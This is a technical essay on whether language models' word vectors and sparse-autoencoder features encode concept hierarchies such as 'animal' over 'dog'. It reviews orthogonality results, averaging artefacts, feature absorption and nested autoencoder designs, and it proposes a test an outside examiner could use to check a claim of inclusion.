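The step from "animal" to "mammal" adds whatever distinguishes mammals from other animals and doesn't change the animal score. For example, "animal" might be $(2, 0)$, "mammal" $(2, 1)$ and "bird" $(2, -1)$. The difference between "mammal" and "bird", $(0, 2)$, is then also at right angles to "animal". Park and colleagues prove that these relations hold if vectors meeting their definition exist, although they expect a trained model to have only approximate versions of those vectors.

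### What the cosine should be

The right angle fixes the cosine between child and parent:

$$\cos(c, p) = \frac{c \cdot p}{|c|\,|p|} = \frac{|p|^2}{|c|\,|p|} = \frac{|p|}{|c|}$$

In the example, this is $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89. The child's vector is always longer than the parent's, so the relation, unlike closeness, holds in only one direction. If the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to "animal", the step back can't be at right angles to "mammal".

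In September 2026, researchers reported a cosine of about 0.72 between parent and child vectors. That cosine alone doesn't show whether the step from parent to child is at a right angle to the parent's vector, because every cosine between 0 and 1 fits a right angle at some ratio of lengths. For a cosine of 0.72, the child's vector would have to be 1.39 times as long as the parent's, and the step would be almost as long as the parent's vector. Researchers also often rescale vectors to length 1 before comparing them. Two rescaled vectors with a cosine of 0.72 can't have this right angle, since the step between them makes an angle of about 112 degrees with the parent. To test for the right angle, an examiner needs the original lengths as well as the cosine.

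### The test on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the proposal on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each WordNet concept, they collected all the words below it, so "dog" is on both the mammal list and the animal list. They kept the 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They "whitened" the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that they average zero and vary equally in every direction.

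The researchers estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the rest. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. This is good evidence that Gemma's vectors for the words in a WordNet category share something that its vectors for other words lack.

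Also as predicted, the cosine between $p$ and $c - p$ was close to zero across the noun concepts, but it was far from zero when the parent was chosen at random. The results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

In a further test, Park and colleagues added the step from "plant" to "animal" to $\ell(x)$. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. The log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but the standard deviation was 1.2, so the odds between two particular words, such as "dog" and "snake", typically changed by a factor of about three, up or down. These changes are the same for any $\ell(x)$ and can be calculated from the stored vectors alone, so the test involves no text. It is therefore another measurement of the geometry and doesn't show what the earlier layers compute.

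### What averaging guarantees

Some right angles appear for a reason that has nothing to do with language. Suppose that a parent's vector is the plain average of its $n$ children's vectors:

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - p)\cdot p = (p - p) \cdot p = 0$$

The average product of the step and the parent is therefore zero whatever the children are, even if they are lists of random numbers. Individual steps may still not be at right angles to the parent. If the children are $(3, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the parent is $(2, 0)$ and both steps lie along it, with products of 2 and −2 that cancel out.

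In a space of many dimensions, though, each individual step from parent to child also tends to be nearly at right angles to the parent, because unrelated vectors there are nearly at right angles to one another. If the $n$ children are exactly at right angles to one another and all have length $L$, then $c_i \cdot p$ and $|p|^2$ both equal $L^2/n$, so every step is exactly at right angles to the parent and the cosine between child and parent is $1/\sqrt{n}$. For two children that cosine is 0.71, so averaging the vectors for "teapot" and "justice" could produce a "parent" with almost exactly the cosine reported in September 2026.

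Park and colleagues do not use the plain average. If $m$ is the average of a concept's word vectors and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary around it, their estimate is

$$p = (u \cdot m)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{\Sigma^{\dagger} m}{|\Sigma^{\dagger} m|}$$

where $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ is an inverse of $\Sigma$, or the nearest thing to one. This favours directions in which the concept's words agree. If the words varied equally in all directions, $p$ would be exactly $m$. A concept may have only about 50 words in a space of 2,048 dimensions, which is too few to estimate $\Sigma$ well, so the researchers used a method that pulls the estimate towards equal variation, and so pulls $p$ towards the plain average.

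Part of the guarantee holds whatever $\Sigma$ is. Since $p \cdot m = |p|^2$ by construction, the words used to estimate $p$ have the right animal score on average. If the children's lists divide up the parent's list, and each child is weighted by the size of its list, the steps from $p$ to the plain averages of the children's words must also have an average product of zero with $p$. This need not hold for the steps to the children's estimated vectors, which are the steps Park and colleagues measured. Their estimator therefore makes the result more likely but does not guarantee it.

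### Random categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a broader objection, that the right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. It illustrates this with a language of six letters in a space of six dimensions. Whitening can make the six vectors perpendicular. Now declare that *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and that *a* is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". If the blegg vector is the average of its three letters, the step from "blegg" to "lant" is at right angles to "blegg", although both categories are nonsense. (The critique uses the sum of the three vectors, for which this fails, but the average repairs the example.)

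Gemma represents about 256,000 possible outputs as vectors in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular. But the cosine between two random vectors in that many dimensions is typically only about 0.02, which the critics argue is close enough to perpendicular. They repeated the plots from an early version of Park and colleagues' paper using emotion words, categories of unrelated objects, and random numbers in place of Gemma's trained vectors, and the plots looked much the same. Joy seemed to be at right angles to sadness, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

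Park replied that the critics had plotted joy words without estimating a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for both emotions from the critics' word lists, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22, and the cosine between sadness and the difference of the two vectors was 0.68. His account doesn't predict a right angle in this case, because neither emotion is the parent of the other.

He also agreed that the original experiments needed more controls, and the revised paper added the random parents and the shuffled vectors. The random parents answer part of the objection. If $p$ and $c$ were unrelated vectors of equal length, they would be nearly perpendicular to each other, but the cosine between $c - p$ and $p$ would be about −0.71, so high dimensions alone don't make $c - p$ perpendicular to $p$.

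Overlapping word lists are enough to produce the right angles. When Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words, the right angles remained because every word on the child's list was still on the parent's. To remove this effect, they estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. The real vectors still gave cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones gave cosines of about −0.2.

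The cosine of −0.2 is about what we would expect from averaging. When the word vectors are unrelated, a parent's average depends only on which words were sampled, and a child sampled separately shares only some of those words. If the child has 40% of the parent's words, plain averages give a cosine of −0.21. Real animal words have a common component that outweighs this noise, so separate sampling makes little difference for them.

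The revised control is a good answer to the claim that nonsense categories behave just like real ones, but it doesn't remove the effect of averaging. The parent's words still come from its children's lists, so the component that animal words share is still roughly an average of the components shared by mammal words, by bird words, and so on. We would expect this result if animal words resembled one another and mammal words resembled one another more, even without any further fact about mammals being a kind of animal.

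*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) gives another reason for caution in interpreting right angles. In its simulations, a simplified model with enough dimensions tended to learn nearly perpendicular vectors for its concepts, whether or not the concepts depended on one another.

### Words that occur together

Animal words may resemble one another in Gemma simply because they occur together in text. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, develop this explanation for word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words found near it. They measure how strongly two words $i$ and $j$ attract each other by

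$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding them close together and $P_iP_j$ is what that probability would be if they were independent. The measure is 0 for words that meet as often as chance predicts and 1 for words that meet three times as often.

Nava and Wyart assume that $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of steps $d$ between the two words in WordNet, and falls with each step. This fits the averages in real text well, though individual pairs vary. One of their examples has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". The fitted curve is

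$$f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235d}$$

which gives 0.57 for "tree" and "plant", 0.17 for "tree" and "organism", and 0.05 for "tree" and "animal".

They prove that vectors built from such numbers separate the words into broad groups before narrow ones. The first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most, gives all the words the same sign. The next splits plants from animals, and later ones split flowers from trees and birds from fish. The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose we give plant words positive numbers and animal words matching negative ones, then replace each word's number with a weighted sum of all the numbers, where each weight is the $M$ between the two words. "Organism" is equally far from both groups, so their contributions cancel. "Flower" is nearer to the plants and stays positive, while "fish" stays negative. This operation preserves the split between plants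 and animals, which makes the split a principal component. It ranks above the finer splits because it involves more words. With the fitted curve, it accounts for 2.7 units of variation, compared with 1.8 for each of the finer splits.

Nava and Wyart then sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each word at the top. The principal components of both word2vec's vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the predictions much better than they did after shuffling. In this test, "animal" has its own vector, like any other word, so averaging can't explain the result.

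They also repeated Park and colleagues' test without a language model, using vectors computed only from the fitted curve, which has two adjustable numbers. The steps from parent to child were again nearly at right angles to the parent, and shuffling the parents destroyed the pattern. This shows that the right angles can arise without a mechanism devoted to hierarchy, though it doesn't prove that Gemma's geometry arose in the same way. Nava and Wyart leave open how to extend their theory to the training of transformers.

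Co-occurrence is also a poor guide to which concept includes which, because $M_{ij}$ is the same in both directions, like the links in Grindrod's web of words. In Park and colleagues' test, the direction comes from WordNet, which determines which concept's words go on the other's list. Words can also occur together when neither concept includes the other, as "dog" and "leash" presumably often do.

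### Ordering concepts by their attributes

Ordering concepts by their attributes makes inclusion one-way. As in the classical theory, "dog" includes "animal" because it has all the attributes of "animal" and more. Each concept is then a conjunction of attributes, so one concept can include another even when the attributes have different directions.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that the vectors of language models contain an ordering of concepts by inclusion, in the form of a lattice. In a lattice, any two items have a closest item above both, called their join, and a closest item below both, called their meet. The method finds a direction for each attribute and counts one concept as a child of another if the first scores strongly on the second's attributes.

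The method recovered WordNet's inclusions with an F1 score of up to 77.1% for animals in a LLaMA model and 75.6% for foods in Gemma. Directions trained to separate words with an attribute from words without it consistently did better than directions found by averaging, so averaging doesn't account for the success. But errors are frequent for a relation that is supposed to have no exceptions. If precision and recall were both 77%, 23 of every 100 inclusions the method identified would be false.

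The joins suggest that the ordering partly tracks what is typical. For "sparrow" and "robin", the method correctly returned "avian". For "dog" and "wolf", it returned "predator", but "canine" would have been better. Wolves hunt, but a poodle that has never chased anything is still a dog, so being a predator is arguably not part of the criterion for "dog".

### Names in the middle layers

Unembedding vectors belong to the model's last stage and to single pieces of text, so they can't show where a model stores the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked at the layers in between, where the activation at the last piece of a name can represent the whole name. They studied two models from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3 in five domains, including locations and organisms.

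Given a text such as "Osaka is part of", the model has to get from its activation for "Osaka" to "Japan". Sakata and colleagues approximated this part of the computation by a linear map

$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

where $s$ is the activation for the child. They fitted a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction that activations for places in Japan should share. To classify a new place, they chose the parent whose direction gave the highest score. They fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, using only facts that the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice test.

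They also tried to change the model's answer. For "Paris is part of", for example, they would subtract the direction for France, add the one for Germany, and count it as a success if "Germany" became more probable than "France". The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B in percent. "Averaging" uses the mean of the children's activations as the parent's direction.

| Domain | Correct parent, averaging | Correct parent, linear map | Answer changed, averaging | Answer changed, linear map |
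|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 41 | 68 | 42 | 67 |
| Research topics | 29 | 52 | 5 | 35 |
| Persons | 47 | 89 | 10 | 65 |
| Organizations | 35 | 93 | 7 | 57 |
| Organisms | 44 | 72 | 18 | 57 |

The linear map does much better than averaging in every domain. Its directions come from the parents' own activations, so the averaging argument doesn't apply to them. Sakata and colleagues make no claim about right angles between parent and child.

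Not all of these hierarchies show one concept including another. Osaka is part of Japan, but being Osaka doesn't require meeting a criterion for "Japan". Babe Ruth is a person who falls under a concept, not a concept himself. The hierarchy of organisms comes closest to the way "animal" includes "dog".

Some of the method's mistakes were inconsistent across levels. For the Chinese city of Leping, it gave India as the country but Eastern Asia as the region. It classed dolphins as cetaceans, the group that contains whales, but also as fish. Anyone whose concept of a cetacean includes being a mammal would rule out the combination of cetacean and fish. Sakata and colleagues read each level with a separate map, and nothing requires the maps to agree. The model itself had answered these questions correctly, so the inconsistency comes from the reading and is no reason to think that the model's own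 concepts fail to nest. But it shows that an examiner can read a hierarchy off the activations quite accurately, one level at a time, without having found criteria that include one another.

### From angles to inclusion and use

Inclusion can fail even if the right angles are perfect. If "animal" is $(1, 0)$ and "dog" is $(1, 1)$, the difference between them, $(0, 1)$, is at right angles to "animal". But "animal" and "dog" point in different directions, so if each concept is a half-space, some activations count as dogs but not as animals.

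Park and colleagues also assumed which concepts include which in their experiment. They define one concept as subordinate to another when all of its words are on the other's list, and they took the lists from WordNet. Every mammal word would have counted as an animal word whatever Gemma's vectors were, so the angles describe how Gemma arranges words that people have already sorted.

Unembedding vectors are used to predict the next word, which is different from determining what a word applies to. The text "My neighbour is out walking her" makes "dog" likely and "animal" unlikely, but it doesn't follow that the model would classify something as a dog and not an animal. To find the criterion for "dog", an examiner would need to know which things the model describes with each word, and unembedding vectors alone don't contain that information.

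Geometry also gives little evidence about whether a model uses the information, because information can be readable without affecting the output. When Sakata and colleagues applied maps fitted in one domain to another, they could often still identify the right parent, but their interventions to change the model's answers succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. Success also varied between models. For organisms, on facts that all four models knew, interventions succeeded 65% of the time in Llama 3.2 3B but 12% in Qwen3 14B, although the method identified the right parent at least 80% of the time in both.

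Where the interventions succeed, they show that the model uses part of its activation for "Paris" to name the country, which is more than an angle can show. They do not show that "dog" relies on "animal". That would require the model to use its representation of "animal" when deciding whether to call something a dog, and changing the parent that the model names for a given child does not change that decision.

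## Do automatically extracted features nest as concepts do?

Park and colleagues took their hierarchy from WordNet and measured how well a model's word vectors fitted it. A sparse autoencoder learns its features without being given a hierarchy. If its "dog" feature were active only where its "animal" feature was, that nesting couldn't come from the examiner's word lists, but it could come from the autoencoder's training objective. An examiner who finds nested features, or fails to find them, has to work out whether the result comes from the autoencoder or from the network under study.

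### Activation coverage

Researchers usually look for parent and child features by checking how often they are active together. The activation coverage of a possible parent $p$ over a possible child $c$ is

$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{number of inputs on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ are active}}{\text{number of inputs on which } c \text{ is active}}$$

Suppose an examiner runs a language model on 100,000 tokens. The "dog" feature is active on 200 of them, the "animal" feature on 3,000, and both on 190. The coverage of "animal" over "dog" is 190/200, or 0.95, while the coverage of "dog" over "animal" is 190/3,000, or about 0.06. The examiner can therefore use coverage to tell which feature is more general, but can't use the similarity between two vectors, because it is the same in both directions.

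Even a coverage of 1 on a sample would support only factual inclusion.

A very common feature can also have high coverage by chance. Suppose another feature, unrelated to dogs, is active on 96,000 of the 100,000 tokens. It should then be active on about 192 of the 200 dog tokens, which gives it a coverage of 0.96 over "dog", slightly higher than that of "animal". The examiner can correct for this by dividing the coverage by the parent's share of all tokens. "Animal" then gets 0.95/0.03, or about 32, while the common feature gets 0.96/0.96, or 1, which is what chance would produce.

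This correction doesn't remove every false parent. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) studied features of GPT-2 small, an old language model. One feature was active on about 20% of the test tokens, but they found no meaning in those tokens. Its direction was similar to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Its coverage of narrower features should have been about 0.2 by chance, but many narrower features with clear meanings were active only where it was. It therefore counted as their parent, despite having nothing identifiable in common with them.

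Another feature in the same study responded to expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". The coverage test counted a feature that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat" as its child, because the time feature was also active on those party names. It was only weakly active, but the formula counts any activation above zero.

### The reconstruction condition

Cao and colleagues propose a second condition that a parent and child must meet. They train a linear probe to tell the tokens that activate the child feature from all other tokens, and treat the probe's direction $d_c^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. If $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the directions that the autoencoder uses for the child and the parent when it rebuilds activations, the score is

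$$S = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

All the directions have length 1. The score is high only if both features help rebuild the child's concept. For example, let $d_c^*$ be $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the parent $(1, 0, 0)$ and the child $(0, 1, 0)$. The two products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6. If the supposed parent were $(0, 0, 1)$, the score would be 0, however high its coverage. The party-name feature scored much lower with the time feature than the other two children, which did respond to narrower kinds of time expression.

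Coverage is still needed alongside the new condition. One genuine child of the time feature responds to "Monday". The child's probe was closer to a feature for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" than to the time feature, so the prefix feature would have ranked higher as its parent on reconstruction score alone. Coverage is supposed to rule this out by requiring the parent to be active wherever the child is.

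The condition is a sensible way to remove accidental pairs, but it tests parthood rather than inclusion. A high score is evidence that the parent's direction is part of the child's. The condition would reject the detectors for red and visible light, for example, because the first includes the second without having it as a part. The probe also learns from the child feature's own activations, so if a "dog" feature misses poodles, the "true" direction of its concept will probably be wrong for poodles too.

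### A parent feature with holes

Low coverage can be as misleading as high coverage. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues showed this in *A is for Absorption* (2024), using concepts whose relation is certain. The word "short" starts with S, so any token that meets the criterion for being the word "short" also meets the criterion for starting with S.

"A Is for Absorption" tested Gemma-2-2B with prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. The paper also trained a probe for each letter and looked for the closest feature in autoencoders published by Google DeepMind. In one autoencoder, a feature classified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most of these words but not on "short", where a different feature that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

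The researchers then removed features one at a time while Gemma was processing "short". Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other feature did. This feature's direction had a component along the S probe only about a fifth as large as the main S feature's. But on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually was, so it supplied a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers took this component out of the feature's direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

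Gemma therefore still had and used the information that "short" starts with S, but the autoencoder's S feature did not activate on the word. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed the general one's direction. If the S feature is inactive on every token that activates the "short" feature, the coverage is 0 even though the spelling guarantees inclusion. Low coverage between two features of an ordinary autoencoder is therefore poor evidence against inclusion in the network.

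To estimate how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues counted the words that a probe classified correctly but on which the main features for the letter were inactive and a single other feature had taken over their effect. They found such cases in every one of the hundreds of autoencoders they tested. The rate was higher in autoencoders with larger dictionaries or fewer active features per token. The measured rates are probably too low, because the count leaves out words on which several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature is still weakly active.

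Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a general feature breaks up into narrower ones that together cover its cases. In another autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L". An examiner can recover "starts with L" by joining the two with "or", but the autoencoder has no single parent feature whose coverage the examiner could calculate, even if the network itself has the general concept. Absorption is harder to repair because the S feature looks complete until someone tests it on a word it misses.

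### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Training rewards an autoencoder for rebuilding activations accurately and penalises it for using many features or activating them strongly. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption can lower the penalty without reducing accuracy.

Let $a$ be the direction for "animal" and $d$ the direction for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. The network's activation is $a$ for an animal that isn't a dog and $a + d$ for a dog. The autoencoder has an "animal" feature with direction $a$ and a "dog" feature with direction $d + \delta a$, where $\delta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of "animal" the "dog" feature has absorbed. For a dog, the autoencoder can set the "animal" feature to $1 - \delta$ and the "dog" feature to 1:

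$$(1-\delta)\,a + (d + \delta a) = a + d$$

The result is exactly right for every value of $\delta$. But the total activation is $2 - \delta$, so it falls as absorption increases. If dogs make up a share $p_{\text{dog}}$ of the inputs and other animals a share $p_{\text{other}}$, the average penalty is proportional to

$$p_{\text{dog}}(2-\delta) + p_{\text{other}}$$

With 2% dogs and 8% other animals, the penalty is 0.12 when $\delta$ is 0 and 0.10 when $\delta$ is 1, so complete absorption reduces it by a sixth. The "animal" feature then does not activate on any dog, so its coverage over "dog" is 0.

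Many autoencoders keep every direction at length 1, which makes the drop in total activation smaller but doesn't remove it. At $\delta = 1$ the "dog" feature would need an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the total for a dog would fall from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. Limiting the number of active features creates a similar incentive, since a dog now uses one active feature instead of two.

The proof compares dictionaries of this form and doesn't show that training will find the one with the lowest loss. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained small autoencoders on artificial data with four true features. When the four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder's feature for the first absorbed the direction of the second.

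In a more realistic version, the parent's strength varied and absorption was only partial. The parent feature activated at 1 when the parent occurred alone, but at 0.22 when the child was also present. When the parent's true strength fell to 0.75, the feature did not activate. An examiner who raises the cut-off to exclude pairs like "time" and "Democrat" will therefore also lose some genuine pairs in which the child has absorbed most of the parent.

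### When a family collapses into one feature

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" in a different sense. It examines when an autoencoder would do better without any child features, for example by collapsing apple, banana and pear into a single "fruit" direction. The parent feature then replaces its children, the reverse of Chanin and colleagues' case, in which the parent stops firing and the child remains.

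In their model, each child's direction is $v + \alpha r_i$. The part $v$ is common to the whole family, $r_i$ is peculiar to one child, and $\alpha$ determines how much the children differ. All of these parts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Suppose $k$ children are present at once and every active feature costs $\lambda$. An autoencoder with one feature per child rebuilds the activation perfectly at a cost of $\lambda k$. An autoencoder with only the "fruit" feature pays $\lambda$ once, but it loses everything peculiar to the children, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single feature is cheaper when $\lambda$ exceeds

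$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For example, suppose an apple, a banana and a pear are all present and $\alpha^2 = 0.25$. The threshold is then $0.25 \times 3/2 = 0.375$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with three separate features and $0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25$ with the "fruit" feature, so the family collapses. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, the loss is 0.9 with separate features and 1.05 with the "fruit" feature, so the children keep their own features.

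When only one child is present, collapse never lowers the loss, because using the child's own feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss and using the "fruit" feature adds $\lambda + \alpha^2$. This limits how far the formula applies to language, since a token such as "apple" usually brings up only one member of the family.

Zhang and colleagues found that the formula agreed with simulated data in all 30 settings they tried. However, the simulation compared the same two quantities as the formula, so it mainly checks the algebra. Autoencoders that they trained came close to the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. For Pythia-160m, a small language model, they measured how much better its autoencoders' directions matched the shared direction of a WordNet family than the directions of the family's members. This difference should be smaller for families with a higher threshold. In families held out for the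 test, the correlation between the difference and the threshold was −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. Randomly assembled families didn't reproduce these correlations.

Zhang and colleagues adopted this measure only after their preregistered one failed. They had predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower and got +0.41, which they attribute mostly to differences in family size. The test on new families makes the later result more credible, but it still comes from a single small model. Their interventions also did not distinguish parents from children, because adding either direction to the activations raised the model's score for the parent category by the same amount.

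The formula shows that an "apple" feature may be missing because the extraction method penalizes active features, so an examiner can't conclude from its absence that the network fails to distinguish apples from pears.

### Autoencoders that encourage nesting

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the training so that a hole in a parent feature has a cost. They named their design after Russian nesting dolls. The dictionary has a fixed order, and several opening stretches of it must each rebuild the activation on their own. In the version for Gemma-2-2B, these were the first 2,048 features, the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If $\hat{x}_m$ is what the first $m$ features produce for an activation $x$, training minimises the sum of all the errors:

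$$\sum_m |x - \hat{x}_m|^2$$

Suppose the first group includes "animal" but not "dog". If "animal" is inactive on a dog, the first group outputs zero, and its squared error for $a + d$ is 2. If "animal" has an activation of 1, the error is only 1. The later "dog" feature can't reduce the first group's error, because that group's reconstruction doesn't include it.

At an average of 40 active features per token, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05 for first letters, compared with 0.49 for a similar autoencoder without nested groups. It needed an average of one feature per letter instead of three, but accounted for slightly less of the variation in Gemma's activations, 70% instead of 72%.

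Bussmann and colleagues also traced how a general feature lost one of its words in a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary autoencoder with 300 features had one for female words, which was active on "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an autoencoder with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature was not active on "Lily", which now had its own feature. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 features also had a "Lily" feature, but its general feature for female words was still active on "Lily".

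Both autoencoders were applied to the same Gemma model, so a difference in Gemma's concepts can't explain the drop from 0.49 to 0.05. Most of the holes in the ordinary autoencoder must have come from its own training.

The Matryoshka design encourages general features but doesn't require nesting, so a late feature may be active where no related early feature is. The early features are those that help most with rebuilding activations in general, and they need not be parent concepts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the design doesn't guarantee that the same features will recur across training runs.

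### Autoencoders that force nesting

The Tree autoencoder of Cao and colleagues goes further. It arranges the features in layers and can assign a feature a parent from an earlier layer. A gate then silences the child whenever the parent is silent:

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$f_c(x)$ is the activation the child would have without the gate, and the star marks the activation after gating. As in the Matryoshka design, each layer together with the ones before it must reconstruct the network's activation. Training therefore favors parents that contribute to the child's concept over parents that are merely active at the same time.

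The program initially assigns children to parents without regard to meaning. Periodically during training, it takes features that have been inactive for more than ten million tokens and gives them to parents whose rebuilding error is large relative to the number of children they already have. Each reassigned feature must then learn to add something useful on the tokens where its new parent is active.

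Cao and colleagues compared four kinds of autoencoder on GPT-2 small. They drew 100 parents from the more active half of each dictionary and checked whether the supposed children met both conditions. Parent-child pairs from the Tree autoencoder passed much more often than pairs from the ordinary, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit designs. The Tree autoencoder was about as good as the Matryoshka design at avoiding absorption and splitting, and it rebuilt activations more accurately. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time on average, so they seemed to divide up its cases. But the Tree autoencoder had more features that were never active, and some of its pairs failed the reconstruction condition.

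These results show that the design works as its makers intended. They are much weaker evidence about GPT-2, because the gate and the training promote the properties that the test measures. The gate gives every pair on the tree a coverage of 1, and it would do so even for a network whose concepts didn't nest at all.

The gate may have helped to produce the odd pairs, since both the very common feature and the time feature came from Tree autoencoders. A party-name feature placed under "time" can be active only when "time" is, so making "time" slightly active on party names can reduce the training loss. The gate can't explain every such case, because Cao and colleagues also found an unrelated pair with a coverage of 0.98 in a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has no gate.

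An examiner who finds a tree of features therefore needs separate evidence that the network nests its concepts. Chanin and colleagues' removal experiment comes closer to such evidence because it measured Gemma's own answers. It showed that Gemma was using information about the first letter of "short" at a point where the autoencoder's S feature did not activate.

### Data with a known hierarchy

Nobody has a complete list of a real language model's features, so researchers can check an autoencoder's features against the right answer only with artificial data. On a small artificial tree, Bussmann and colleagues' autoencoder kept parent features active alongside their children, while an ordinary autoencoder turned the parents off.

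*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a much larger test. They generated activations from 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space and arranged 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child feature could occur only if its parent did, and no two children of the same parent could occur together, just as nothing is both a dog and a bird. Each feature was a single direction, as sparse autoencoders assume. An autoencoder that fails under these conditions is unlikely to do better on a real network.

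The researchers trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 features, and scored every learned feature as a detector for the true feature whose direction it matched best. The Matryoshka design did best, with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common true features, so the activations contained information that even the best autoencoder failed to recover. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers made the trees deeper. Part of the shortfall may come from the size of the dictionaries. The researchers deliberately made them smaller than the number of true features because they expect the same to be true for real language models.

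A good average score can also hide a complete failure for one pair. Suppose a parent occurs in 1,000 samples and one of its children occurs in 100 of those. If the parent's feature doesn't activate on exactly those 100 and makes no other mistakes, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.9. Its F1 score is then 0.95, even though its coverage over that child is 0. An examiner therefore can't tell from an F1 score of 0.88 how many of the true parent–child pairs the autoencoder preserved.

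Accurate rebuilding is an even worse guide. Matching Pursuit autoencoders choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) tests them on its own artificial hierarchies. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, they rebuilt the activations best but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations even better but recovered the features even less well, because they were using accidental overlaps between directions.

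All these tests check whether an autoencoder finds a hierarchy that exists. For a design that forces nesting, it is at least as important to check whether the autoencoder produces a hierarchy when none exists. Researchers could check this with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's software, which lets them change any part of the artificial data, including the trees. If a Tree autoencoder trained on entirely independent features still produced many pairs that passed both of Cao and colleagues' conditions, then passing them would be weak evidence of a hierarchy in GPT-2.

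## How could an outside examiner test a claim of inclusion?

Suppose the makers of a model that accepts pictures and text claim that it applies "dog" only where it applies "animal". An examiner who looked only at angles between word vectors, or at nested features, might learn more about the method than about the model. Other published methods address the claim more directly, and an examiner could combine them into one test. Researchers have tried these methods separately, but the combination is only a proposal.

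The closest precedent concerns self-driving cars. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods*, checked whether networks that detect objects follow rules such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". The networks had no label for "eye", so Schwalbe trained a linear probe to find eyes from a few examples. Fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, then gave a score for how well the network complied with each rule. One standard formula gives "if A, then B" the truth value

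$$\min(1,\; 1 - a + b)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the truth values of A and B. If "this is a dog" is true to degree 0.9 and "this is an animal" to degree 0.3, the rule connecting them is true to degree 0.4. Schwalbe found that low scores exposed a substantial number of errors while the networks were running.

Inclusion is stricter than these rules, which hold only "usually" and so allow exceptions. A single thing that the model classifies as a dog but not as an animal refutes inclusion, even if people would classify it the same way, because the claim is about the model's own criteria.

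### Decisions to make in advance

The examiner should write down the model version, layer, cut-offs and domain before looking at results. A model with 40 layers and ten plausible cut-offs for each of the two concepts has 4,000 combinations, and someone who tries them all will probably find one that supports the claim.

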